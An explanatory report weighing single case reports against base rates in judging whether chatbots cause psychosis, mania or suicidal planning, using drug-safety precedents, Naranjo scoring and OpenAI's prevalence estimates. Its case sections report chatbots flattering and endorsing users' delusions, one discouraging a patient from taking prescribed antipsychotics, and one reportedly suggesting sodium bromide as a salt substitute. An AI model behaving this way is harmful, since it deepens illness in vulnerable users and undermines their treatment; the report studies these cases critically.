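# Single cases and base rates in judging whether chatbots harm mental health

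## What do single cases and base rates each claim to show?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known, in late 2022, and three years later counted about 800 million weekly users. Over the same years, relatives, journalists and psychiatrists described users who became deluded, went into hospital or died after long exchanges with a chatbot. People disagree about whether chatbots caused these harms, and how often, and the two sides tend to cite different kinds of evidence.

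A single case describes what happened to one person. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, retell a press account of an Ontario man who opened ChatGPT to help with his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, grew paranoid, and lost sleep and appetite. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. A base rate gives the share of users in some state. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both claims can be true, because the case is about what caused one man's breakdown, while the rate measures how common such signs are among users, whatever the cause.

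In August 2023, before the cases emerged, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. As PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* summarises his argument, the user seems to be talking to something alive while knowing that it is a machine, and this "cognitive dissonance" could set off psychosis in a predisposed person. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he based this on his own trials of chatbots and a gut feeling. Users and relatives then began writing to him, and his next editorial, Østergaard (2025), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, was subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". That year newspapers reported deaths, families sued, and in October OpenAI published its percentages.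 A day later, as Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis*, the New York Times ran an opinion article by Steven Adler, a former leader of safety research at the company. Østergaard is personally "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but calls that opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it did not come.

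### The terms, in one invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 regular users, and 30 of them have a first episode of psychosis within a year. The 30 is the *numerator*, the number of people harmed, and the 100,000 is the *denominator*, the number they are compared with. A denominator can also consist of conversations or years of use, and the choice affects how common the harm seems. Thirty cases in 50 million conversations sounds much rarer than 30 in 100,000 people.

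*Incidence* counts the new cases that arise over a period, here 30 per 100,000 a year. *Prevalence* counts all the cases that exist at a point or during a period. Suppose another 400 users already had a psychotic illness when the year began. The prevalence for that year would then be 430.

Neither number is enough to judge the chatbot's role without knowing how many users would have fallen ill anyway. Estimating that requires the *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs in a population whether or not the suspected cause is present. Suppose that among 100,000 people of the same ages and habits who never use the chatbot, 20 have a first psychosis in the year. Dividing the rate among users by the rate among these comparable non-users gives the *relative risk*, here 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. If the groups are alike in everything else, the chatbot accounts for about ten of the thirty cases.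 If the second group had also had 30 cases, the relative risk would be 1, and the thirty cases among users would not be evidence that the chatbot had added any.

A relative risk above 1 is evidence of *general causation*, meaning that an exposure can cause a harm at all. *Specific causation* means that the exposure caused a particular person's harm. Call one of the thirty Maria. From the count alone, she has roughly a one in three chance of being among the ten, but more counting can't show whether she is. Judging that requires her history: when the beliefs began, what the chat logs contain, how she was sleeping, and who in her family has been ill. A *case report* is a clinician's published account of one patient's history, course and treatment, and it is stronger evidence than a newspaper article about the same patient.

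Suppose nobody has counted cases, and three psychiatrists each describe a patient like Maria. In drug safety, their reports would be called a *signal*, which is information that suggests a possible causal link and deserves investigation but doesn't prove the link. Signals often come from *spontaneous reporting*, which collects reports of harm from whoever chooses to send them. These reports cover an unknown share of the cases, and the system doesn't count the people exposed. *Active surveillance* looks for harms in a defined population without waiting for reports, and only a method like this could have produced the 30 and the 20.

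OpenAI's 0.07% is an estimated prevalence over one week, not a base rate, because everyone counted uses the chatbot. A low figure like this is compatible with real harm. In the example, only thirty users (0.03%) fall ill in the year, but the chatbot made ten of them psychotic. A harrowing case may also be one the chatbot didn't cause, since twenty of the thirty would have fallen ill without it.

### Why psychosis, mania and suicidal planning are hard to attribute

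Psychosis is a loss of contact with the reality other people share. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes the charity Psychosis Australia, which says it alters "thinking, beliefs, feelings and emotions, motivation and perception". Its chief signs are delusions, which are false beliefs held despite contrary evidence, and hallucinations, such as hearing voices. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep, and it can also involve delusions. Suicidal planning goes beyond thoughts of death or suicide to considering how to act on them.

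The press uses the term "AI psychosis", but *AI-associated psychosis* is more careful. It refers to psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen during chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis and does not specify a cause. Researchers most often suspect that the mechanism is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user when a friend or clinician might gently object.

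All three conditions have many causes and are common enough that any group of several hundred million people will include many cases, whatever software they use. Torous warns that press accounts may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. He also says that even when a chatbot seems to have triggered the illness, the user has often been awake all night and cut off from other people, which can push a genetically predisposed person into psychosis. Psychotic and bipolar illnesses often begin between the mid-teens and the late twenties, and young people are heavy users of chatbots. A Montreal psychiatrist cites an estimate on Stuff, a South African technology site, that around 64% of American teenagers use them. Some first episodes will therefore follow months of chatbot use by coincidence.

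The order of events can also mislead. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in a first episode of psychosis often ask a search engine about their delusions in the early stages. Chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs), are replacing search engines, so a long chat log may be an early symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse.

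Torous and two co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, which Torous believes is very rare. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness, for instance by keeping a patient up all night with a make-believe romance. As a co-author, it encourages a person towards risky acts through a story that grows over time. It can also be merely the object of a delusion, as radios and televisions were before it, in which case taking it away would probably not stop a developing schizophrenia. Torous grants that the comparison with television is imperfect, because a chatbot talks back.

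In the invented example, an amplifier would not add to the 30 new cases. It would harm people among the 400 who were already ill, so a study of first episodes would miss the effect.

### How people misjudge both kinds of evidence

For half a century, psychologists have studied how people use a vivid description and a proportion when they have both. The standard experiment comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One description was of Jack, who was careful and conservative and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

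The mix should have made a large difference. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior odds with new evidence, the odds that a given description belongs to an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the second group (70/30 divided by 30/70). If the first group gives a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer, the second should give it about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. People used the proportions correctly when asked about a man they had been told nothing about, answering 30% and 70%. But when they read about Dick, a capable, well-liked man of 30 whose description gave no clue to his work, the median answer in both groups was 50%, so even a worthless description led them to ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and a man who breaks down after weeks of flattery from a chatbot closely resembles most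 people's picture of chatbot harm.

In a second classic problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and the rest are green. A witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was blue, and tests show that he gets the colour right 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was blue is 41%, as *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?* reports, though most people say 80%. In 100 such accidents, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue cabs blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green cabs blue, so he would be right in 12 of the 29 cases in which he said "blue". Software that scans conversations for signs of crisis has the same problem, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a test that is 99% accurate will, among a million people, flag 99 who have it and about 10,000 who do not.

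Studies have often found base-rate neglect, but its size is disputed. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* treats the lawyer and engineer problem as one of the most studied of its kind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that such errors can be "made to disappear" by wording the problem in frequencies ("12 of 29") instead of probabilities. Collins reviews this dispute point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) reran the engineer problem to test whether people use the base rate once they understand that the descriptions are drawn at random. Later work cited in *An indirect debiasing method* found that frequency wording, or showing people the sampling, can reduce the neglect. In *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, Chan and Feldman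 (2024) set out the design for a close replication of the 1973 studies, which was still being planned, with the analysis fixed in advance.

The evidence is much weaker for a more popular idea, the identifiable victim effect, in which one named sufferer moves people more than a statistic does. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate to Save the Children. Half had first read a short lesson about the effect. Among the others, those who saw a photograph and description of one little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. The lesson reduced average gifts to the girl to $1.36 but left gifts in the statistics group about the same, at $1.26.

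Other research has cast doubt on that result. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which found no effect. A working paper from VU Amsterdam reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature. According to Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect did not hold in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. Five experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* suggest that a named victim reliably stirs stronger feelings but does not lead to larger gifts. *The elusive power of the individual victim* measured support for policies as well as donations, and found no difference between appeals built on one victim and on many. It is therefore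 unsafe to assume that lawmakers act on chatbot cases only because a single victim has swayed them.

A better-founded worry is that the cases the public sees are unrepresentative. The Montreal psychiatrist's team reviewed 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises involving chatbots. Suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear, and only one case came with clinical or police records. Such a collection overstates how often chatbot-related problems end in death, and it can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

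Percentages distort judgment in the other direction. Citing experiments from the late 1990s on life-saving programmes, Small and colleagues report that people respond more to proportions than to numbers of lives. Ten deaths cause great concern in a community of 200 but are "a drop in the bucket" in a population of many millions. This is probably because a percentage has a built-in scale from 0 to 100, while a number of deaths has none. As a result, according to Small (2010), people value a single life much less when the population at risk is large. Even a harm that reaches hundreds of thousands of people will look negligible as a percentage of 800 million users.

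Turning the percentage into a head count brings the opposite risk, denominator neglect, in which readers remember the count but forget the size of the group it came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts 0.07% of 800 million users into 560,000 people a week. The same rate can be written as "one user in 1,400", which most readers will probably find more alarming than 0.07% but less alarming than 560,000. None of the three figures shows how many people would have been in that state without a chatbot.

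## What can a single case prove?

A few patients have sometimes been enough to reveal a new danger. In December 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, wrote to the *Lancet* about thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. He noted that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He asked whether other readers had seen the same. They had, and thalidomide proved to have harmed more than 10,000 children. Rawlins, in *Case reports*, answers people who dismiss such evidence by citing a letter to the *Lancet* as the first sign of that harm, along with the report that first linked practolol, a heart drug, to eye and skin damage.

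Doctors first recognized AIDS in a similar way. On 5 June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control published a short report on five young gay men in Los Angeles with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, two of whom had died. This lung infection almost never occurs in people with working immune systems, so five cases in previously healthy men were enough to suggest that something new was destroying their immunity.

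The best-known failure of case evidence is a report on twelve children that Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published in the *Lancet* in February 1998. The children had bowel trouble and developmental disorders, mostly autism, and the parents of eight linked their child's change in behaviour to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates in Britain fell and measles came back. A Danish study of more than half a million children later found no more autism among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated. The journal retracted the report in 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

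Even an honest version of that report would have proved little. Signs of autism often appear in the second year of life, which is also when most British children had the injection. Among hundreds of thousands of vaccinated toddlers, some will by chance start to lose words in the following week. Severe limb defects and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia had almost no background rate. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) states that a series of cases always has a "mental" control group, the doctor's sense of what would normally happen. McBride gave figures for what he would normally expect. The expected number of cases was close to zero for AIDS but large for autism after a routine vaccination, though few parents could have known that.

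As in the MMR cases, the timing of psychosis in a chatbot user could be a coincidence, since psychosis tends to begin at the ages when people use chatbots most. The suspicion that chatbots contribute to it may still be correct, but more stories of the same kind will not confirm it.

### How often early reports turn out to be right

Vandenbroucke, a Dutch epidemiologist, was answering critics who held that ideas from case reports usually fail on further research. He argued that case reports have a high sensitivity for novelty and perhaps a lower specificity, meaning that they pick up most of what is really new, along with some false alarms. Case reports had prompted most, if not all, of a recent run of drug withdrawals, from slimming pills to painkillers. He found only one study of how often such reports prove correct. In that study 35 out of 47 did, a result he called "amazingly good".

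In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) took the newly suspected reactions reported in four leading medical journals in 1963 and checked what had become of each 18 years later. Of 47 anecdotal reports, 28 were convincing from the start. In half of these, the reaction was immediate, occurred where the drug touched the body, or was already known from another form of the same drug. In the other half, some patients reacted again on a second exposure, and some effects were predictable from the drug's known pharmacology. One of these reports described five people who all developed the same very rare syndrome after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic.

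The remaining 19 reports had no such support, and researchers confirmed only seven of them in the next 18 years. Venning concluded that, at worst, about two-thirds of these anecdotes were false alarms. Eight of the unconfirmed reactions were rare conditions for which Venning found no further published case with the same drug, though British regulators had received a few unvalidated reports of one of them. The other four were common conditions, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. Venning did not count later reports of hair loss as confirmation, because many women lose hair without taking the pill.

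A person who becomes psychotic after weeks of conversation fits none of the groups that Venning found convincing from the start. The better precedent for AI-associated psychosis is therefore 7 in 19, or 37%, rather than 35 in 47. This is only a rough guide because the sample is small, the reports concern drugs, and an unconfirmed reaction may still be real. Confirmation can also take years. One of the seven successes was a 1963 report that the pill might cause heart attacks. It was first verified seven years later, and doctors in general did not accept the link until controlled studies supported it, 13 years after the report.

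Suspicions can also last a long time without support. In 1888 the German physician Paul Ehrlich described aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman, and textbooks later listed pregnancy as a possible cause. A century later, Vandenbroucke and colleagues searched the literature and found more cases, but far fewer than one would expect given how many women had been pregnant since 1888. Several of the women did not improve when the pregnancy ended, or had a later pregnancy without a relapse.

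Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, took 63 newly suspected reactions that five medical journals had reported in 1997 and searched for follow-up work in 2003. For 52 of them (83%), there had been no further detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspected link in three. More than three of the 63 may have been real, because Loke and colleagues were counting later studies, whereas Venning also accepted reports that were convincing when they appeared. Despite the lack of follow-up, one standard British drug reference added 15 of the suspected reactions to its entries and another added seven, though in each only one of the additions had been confirmed.

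Single observations are also a poor way to detect modest risks. Vandenbroucke cites a "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. Under this rule, people notice a hazard unaided only if one doctor or agency sees at least four cases within a fairly short time and the relative risk is at least 4. A chatbot that raised the rate of first psychosis by half, as in the invented example of Maria, would have a relative risk of only 1.5. Psychiatrists might therefore see no unusual wave of patients, as Torous reports of his own hospital, even if the chatbot were causing extra cases.

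There are exceptions in which one patient settles the matter. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds:

- The injury is made of the drug. A kidney stone that consists almost wholly of triamterene, a diuretic, is an example.
- The place or pattern of the injury could hardly have another cause, as when an aspirin tablet held in the mouth leaves an ulcer there.
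- A physical test reproduces the effect, such as a skin patch test for an allergy that needs both the drug and light.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

Further studies are then not needed to show that the drug can cause the harm, though Aronson and Hauben say they are still needed to find out how often it does. A delusion has no chemical composition and no location to examine, so a case of AI-associated psychosis cannot meet these standards. In the closest published case, a 60-year-old man became paranoid and hallucinated after swallowing sodium bromide as a substitute for table salt, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is a known poison that doctors can measure in blood, so the last step, from poison to psychosis, is much better supported than any step in a case where the only exposure was conversation.

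### How doctors assess one patient

Where no definitive test exists, doctors ask a fairly standard set of questions. Did the illness begin within a plausible time after the exposure? Did it fade when the exposure stopped, which pharmacologists call *dechallenge*? Did it return when the exposure resumed, which they call *rechallenge*? Did a larger dose make it worse? Could something else have caused it? Rechallenge is usually the most persuasive because it compares the patient with themselves, but doctors can rarely justify repeating an exposure they suspect is harmful.

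The Naranjo scale assigns points to the answers to these questions. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) developed it in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* because experts kept disagreeing. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 published cases using only the words "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Any two of them agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases. Six weeks later they judged the same cases again with ten scored questions, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%.

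Naranjo and colleagues admit that raters who agreed "could also all be wrong", since nobody knew which reactions the drugs had really caused. The raters disagreed most on the question about alternative causes, which is also the hardest one to answer in psychiatry. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drug-induced liver injury, cites a later Spanish study in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver reactions with the scale and agreed on only 45%. With a scale designed specifically for the liver, they agreed on 72%. No comparable scale exists for chatbots and psychosis, so this report uses the general one mainly to show which evidence is missing.

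National drug-safety centres often use a simpler scheme without points, the WHO-UMC categories, from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden. According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a reaction is "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable, "possible" if the timing is reasonable but other explanations exist, and "probable" if the timing is reasonable and neither disease nor another drug explains it. The highest category is "certain".

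### The woman who looked for her brother

The most detailed published case of new psychosis during chatbot use comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, for depression and anxiety, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic. She understood how language models work but had not previously used a chatbot.

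After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Besides mundane questions, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night with the chatbot, gave it more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" that could let her build an AI with his voice. As she became convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

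A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking fast, and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked with it at length. It now ran on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, when air travel had cut her sleep, the delusions about her brother returned, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. In hospital, she went back on the antipsychotic and recovered within three days.

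Pierre and colleagues did not use the Naranjo scale, on which an answer of "don't know" always scores zero. If their account were scored strictly by LiverTox's instructions, the chatbot would get two points.

| Question | Yes | No | Ms. A | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Hers was among the first |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | Full delusions came after the overnight chats |
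| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Treatment could explain the recovery |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Several things changed at once |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | Sleep loss and a stimulant |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody can score this |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Nobody can score this |
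| Did a larger dose make it worse? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No record of symptoms at different levels of use |
| Was there a similar reaction to an earlier exposure? | +1 | 0 | 0 | She had not used chatbots before |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | Hospital staff observed the psychosis |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". This case's two points make the chatbot a "possible" cause. It is also "possible" under the WHO-UMC categories, because the timing fits but there are other explanations.

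The total depends on how one reads a few facts. Counting her recovery as a dechallenge and her relapse as a rechallenge would add three points and bring the rating to "probable". The rating would instead be "doubtful" if one withheld the two points for timing because she seemed to be already ill when she went looking for her brother's AI. The published account allows this reading, because the search was among the first things she used the chatbot for, and she had already missed a night's sleep by then.

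The relapse is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it first appears, because other possible causes returned with it. In a proper rechallenge, only the suspected cause comes back. Here the patient was also back on the stimulant and the antidepressant, was no longer taking the antipsychotic, and was again short of sleep. The chatbot had changed too. Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they take as support for the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. If agreement from GPT-4o had been essential the first time, we would expect less trouble from a model that agreed less. Still, they conclude from the earlier logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the first delusions.

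LiverTox also instructs users to score each suspected cause separately. Methylphenidate scores three points, one more than the chatbot, because psychosis is a recognised side effect of stimulants, which adds a point on the first question. The other answers are the same for both. A new hazard always starts without that point. This is reasonable when a known hazard is also present, but it means that the scale will tend to miss the first cases of any new harm.

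Sleep loss is harder to classify. The scale counts it as an alternative cause to the chatbot, and Ms. A's work did keep her awake for the first 36 hours. But she spent the next sleepless night talking to ChatGPT. If the conversation kept her awake, the lost sleep was one of the ways the chatbot harmed her, and subtracting a point for it would be a mistake. If she was awake because mania was already beginning, the conversation was a symptom. Her history isn't enough to tell whether the conversation or the mania came first.

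Three of the ten questions have no clear meaning for software. The question about drug levels in the blood doesn't apply, because a chatbot puts nothing into the blood. A placebo would have to be a chatbot that seemed the same to the user but lacked the suspected ingredient, perhaps the flattery, and nobody has tried one on a patient who has recovered from psychosis. One could measure dose in hours or messages, but heavy use before a breakdown may itself be an early symptom.

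Missing answers are common with drugs as well. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* applied the scale to 52 suspected reactions at an Ethiopian hospital in 2025. The answer on rechallenge was "don't know" for about 80% of them, and all but one of the reactions were rated "possible" or "doubtful". A low score for Ms. A is therefore ordinary for a single case and provides little information about chatbots in particular.

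### Cases with a stronger rival cause

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a man in his thirties, with no psychiatric history, whom Shah and Morrin treated in London. He had taken psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked to GPT-4o for long stretches as "post-psychedelic integration" and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI.

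His transcript is more one-sided than Ms. A's. The chatbot mostly agreed with him, though it advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot told him that he had finished the first level of enlightenment. When he asked about mania, it said that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care".

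He also scores two on the Naranjo scale. He gains points because the episode followed chatbot use and doctors observed it, and loses one because drugs could explain it. The timing points mean even less here than for Ms. A. By his own account he had used AI at home and at work for several years, so any illness would have followed the exposure, and he had stayed well through years of it. The drugs, however, were new that week. Shah and Morrin therefore call the chatbot's contribution speculative and the drugs the more likely cause. The scale is too coarse to separate the two cases because it subtracts one point for an alternative cause, however strong.

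The transcript is better evidence for a smaller claim, that the chatbot's advice contributed to the patient's refusal of medication. The emergency department prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. The chatbot discouraged him from taking it, and he then refused it, citing its advice as a reason. Even so, people in a manic state often refuse medication without any encouragement. Weeks later, in a private clinic, he refused olanzapine again, although his family and doctors had by then restricted his chatbot use. That time doctors judged him capable of making the decision, and he recovered without the drug.

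*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a similar problem in Montreal. A 19-year-old with a first psychosis had barely improved after six weeks on antipsychotic tablets and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. According to the summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), the chatbot had supported his fear that "all chemicals are poisons", and he had not been taking the tablets properly. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, helped him change how he used the chatbot, and brought more people back into his life. The psychosis came before the heavy chatbot use, so the case is no evidence that the chatbot made him psychotic. It is decent evidence that he responded poorly because he missed doses, and weaker evidence that he missed them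 because of the chatbot.

Later events can also change which cause seems most likely. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with grandiose delusions and hallucinations after a week without sleep. Her parents had found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months, in which its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She probably also had a viral infection and had been drinking energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. If the case had ended with her recovery from mania, the chatbot would have seemed a more likely cause. Given her family history and later depression, the underlying cause is more likely to be a lifelong illness, although months of late-night conversation might still have brought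 the first episode forward.

### What a chat log adds

Doctors can have better evidence of a patient's exposure to a chatbot than to a drug. A blood test shows how much of a drug was present when the blood was drawn, and patients often misremember what they took. A chat log can preserve every word of the exposure in order, including what the patient wrote before each reply. If it has timestamps, it also shows which nights the patient was awake.

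A chat log can settle questions that would otherwise rest on memory. Ms. A's log shows that she raised the idea of finding her brother, that she asked for magical realism, and that the chatbot both warned and encouraged her. Shah and Morrin found no sign in the London man's transcript that he had asked for a supportive tone. They add that he might have done so in a separate chat they did not have, so even a long transcript may be incomplete. Each log shows beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot endorsed a delusion and told a very ill person that they were not ill. Before such logs appeared in medical journals, most of the evidence that chatbots did this came from the press.

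Aronson and Hauben describe kidney stones containing the drug triamterene. A stone made wholly of triamterene shows that the drug caused it, but a stone with only a trace may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later. Similarly, a chat log may show that a chatbot's phrases ended up inside a delusion, but it can't show whether the delusion would have formed around something else, such as a television programme or a religious text, without the chatbot.

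Anyone with a full transcript could run an experiment that has no equivalent with drugs, by feeding the patient's messages to several language models and comparing the replies. The London patient did a simple version of this after he recovered, when he put the same prompt into a different model and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. The results would be imperfect, because a model's output varies between runs and a real patient would have reacted differently to different answers. Although they could not show whether a dangerous reply caused the illness, they could show whether it was peculiar to one product or version, which matters to a company deciding what to fix.

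In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose that psychiatrists routinely take a "technological history" alongside the usual questions about drugs and alcohol. It would cover which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether the patient has named the chatbot or fallen in love with it, and what happens during a break from it. With the patient's consent, the doctor would also read the transcripts. They compare secure conversation logs with an aircraft's flight recorder, which helps investigators reconstruct a crash. They acknowledge the privacy problem, which is serious because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and logs kept to help investigate deaths would also include the conversations of everyone who came to no harm.

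The question about a break from use may be the most informative of these, and the easiest to answer. In most published cases the patient lost access to the chatbot, started medication and began to sleep at about the same time. A mildly ill patient who stopped using a chatbot for two weeks with no other change in treatment would provide a cleaner dechallenge than Ms. A or the London man did. It would be unethical to delay treatment in a severe case to obtain one.

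### Counting the published cases

Reviews can make the clinical evidence look larger than it is. Abesadze and colleagues say in their abstract that they analysed 35 reported instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use, and they later call these "35 clinical cases". But their table lists 35 publications, and they label only nine as case reports or case series. The rest include surveys, reviews, commentaries and tests of software. "Case 17" is Østergaard's 2023 editorial, in which he guessed that such patients might one day appear. Ten of the 35 were published before ChatGPT existed, the earliest in 2005, and two of these are studies of therapy chatbots that mostly report benefits.

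The nine also vary. Five describe one patient each, including the 19-year-old in Montreal, the man with bromide poisoning, and Ms. A. One concerns chatbots that promoted extreme dieting to thousands of teenagers. The other three are a study of chat logs, a report on three autistic patients, and a Danish search of psychiatric records that found 38 patients. "Case 13", which is not one of the nine, is the Montreal review of 36 crises reported in the press.

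Press accounts also enter the literature indirectly. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) identifies four recurring themes in AI-associated delusions, such as a messianic mission or a romance with the chatbot. Its cases come from an earlier compilation that drew on public reports in outlets including the *New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and *Futurism*. Tong and colleagues disclose this and present their paper as a source of hypotheses. Readers who see the themes in a medical journal could still easily mistake them for the findings of psychiatrists who had examined the patients.

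Several publications may describe the same person, because stories pass from newspapers to compilations to reviews. Drug-safety centres have to search for such duplicates before they count reports. Au Yeung and colleagues note that dramatic cases are more likely to reach a journalist or a journal, and that most known cases come from rich, English-speaking countries. Case reports also leave out people who talk to a chatbot every night for months and stay well.

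## What do company figures on users in distress count?

The users who stay well do appear in the records of the companies that run the chatbots, alongside those who do not. Only the companies can search all these conversations, but for years OpenAI did not look for distress. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company's safety staff analysed a statistical sample of conversations, as Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports. OpenAI published these estimates on 27 October:

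| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The Australian Psychological Society wrote that 1.2 million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation, but that figure covers only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. The number who mention suicidal thoughts at all is probably higher. The rows can't be added to get a total, because some users show more than one sign. The share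 with at least one is between 0.15% and 0.37%, or between 1.2 million and 3 million people.

OpenAI warned that the numbers are initial estimates of rare events that are hard to detect, and that small differences in how it measures these events can have a significant effect. It said the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop and as users behave differently, and that later measurements may not be comparable.

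There is also no earlier measurement to compare the company's figures with. Ms. A first became ill while using GPT-4o, but the sample dates from after GPT-5's release, so it can't show how common signs of psychosis were in the months when the first widely reported cases arose.

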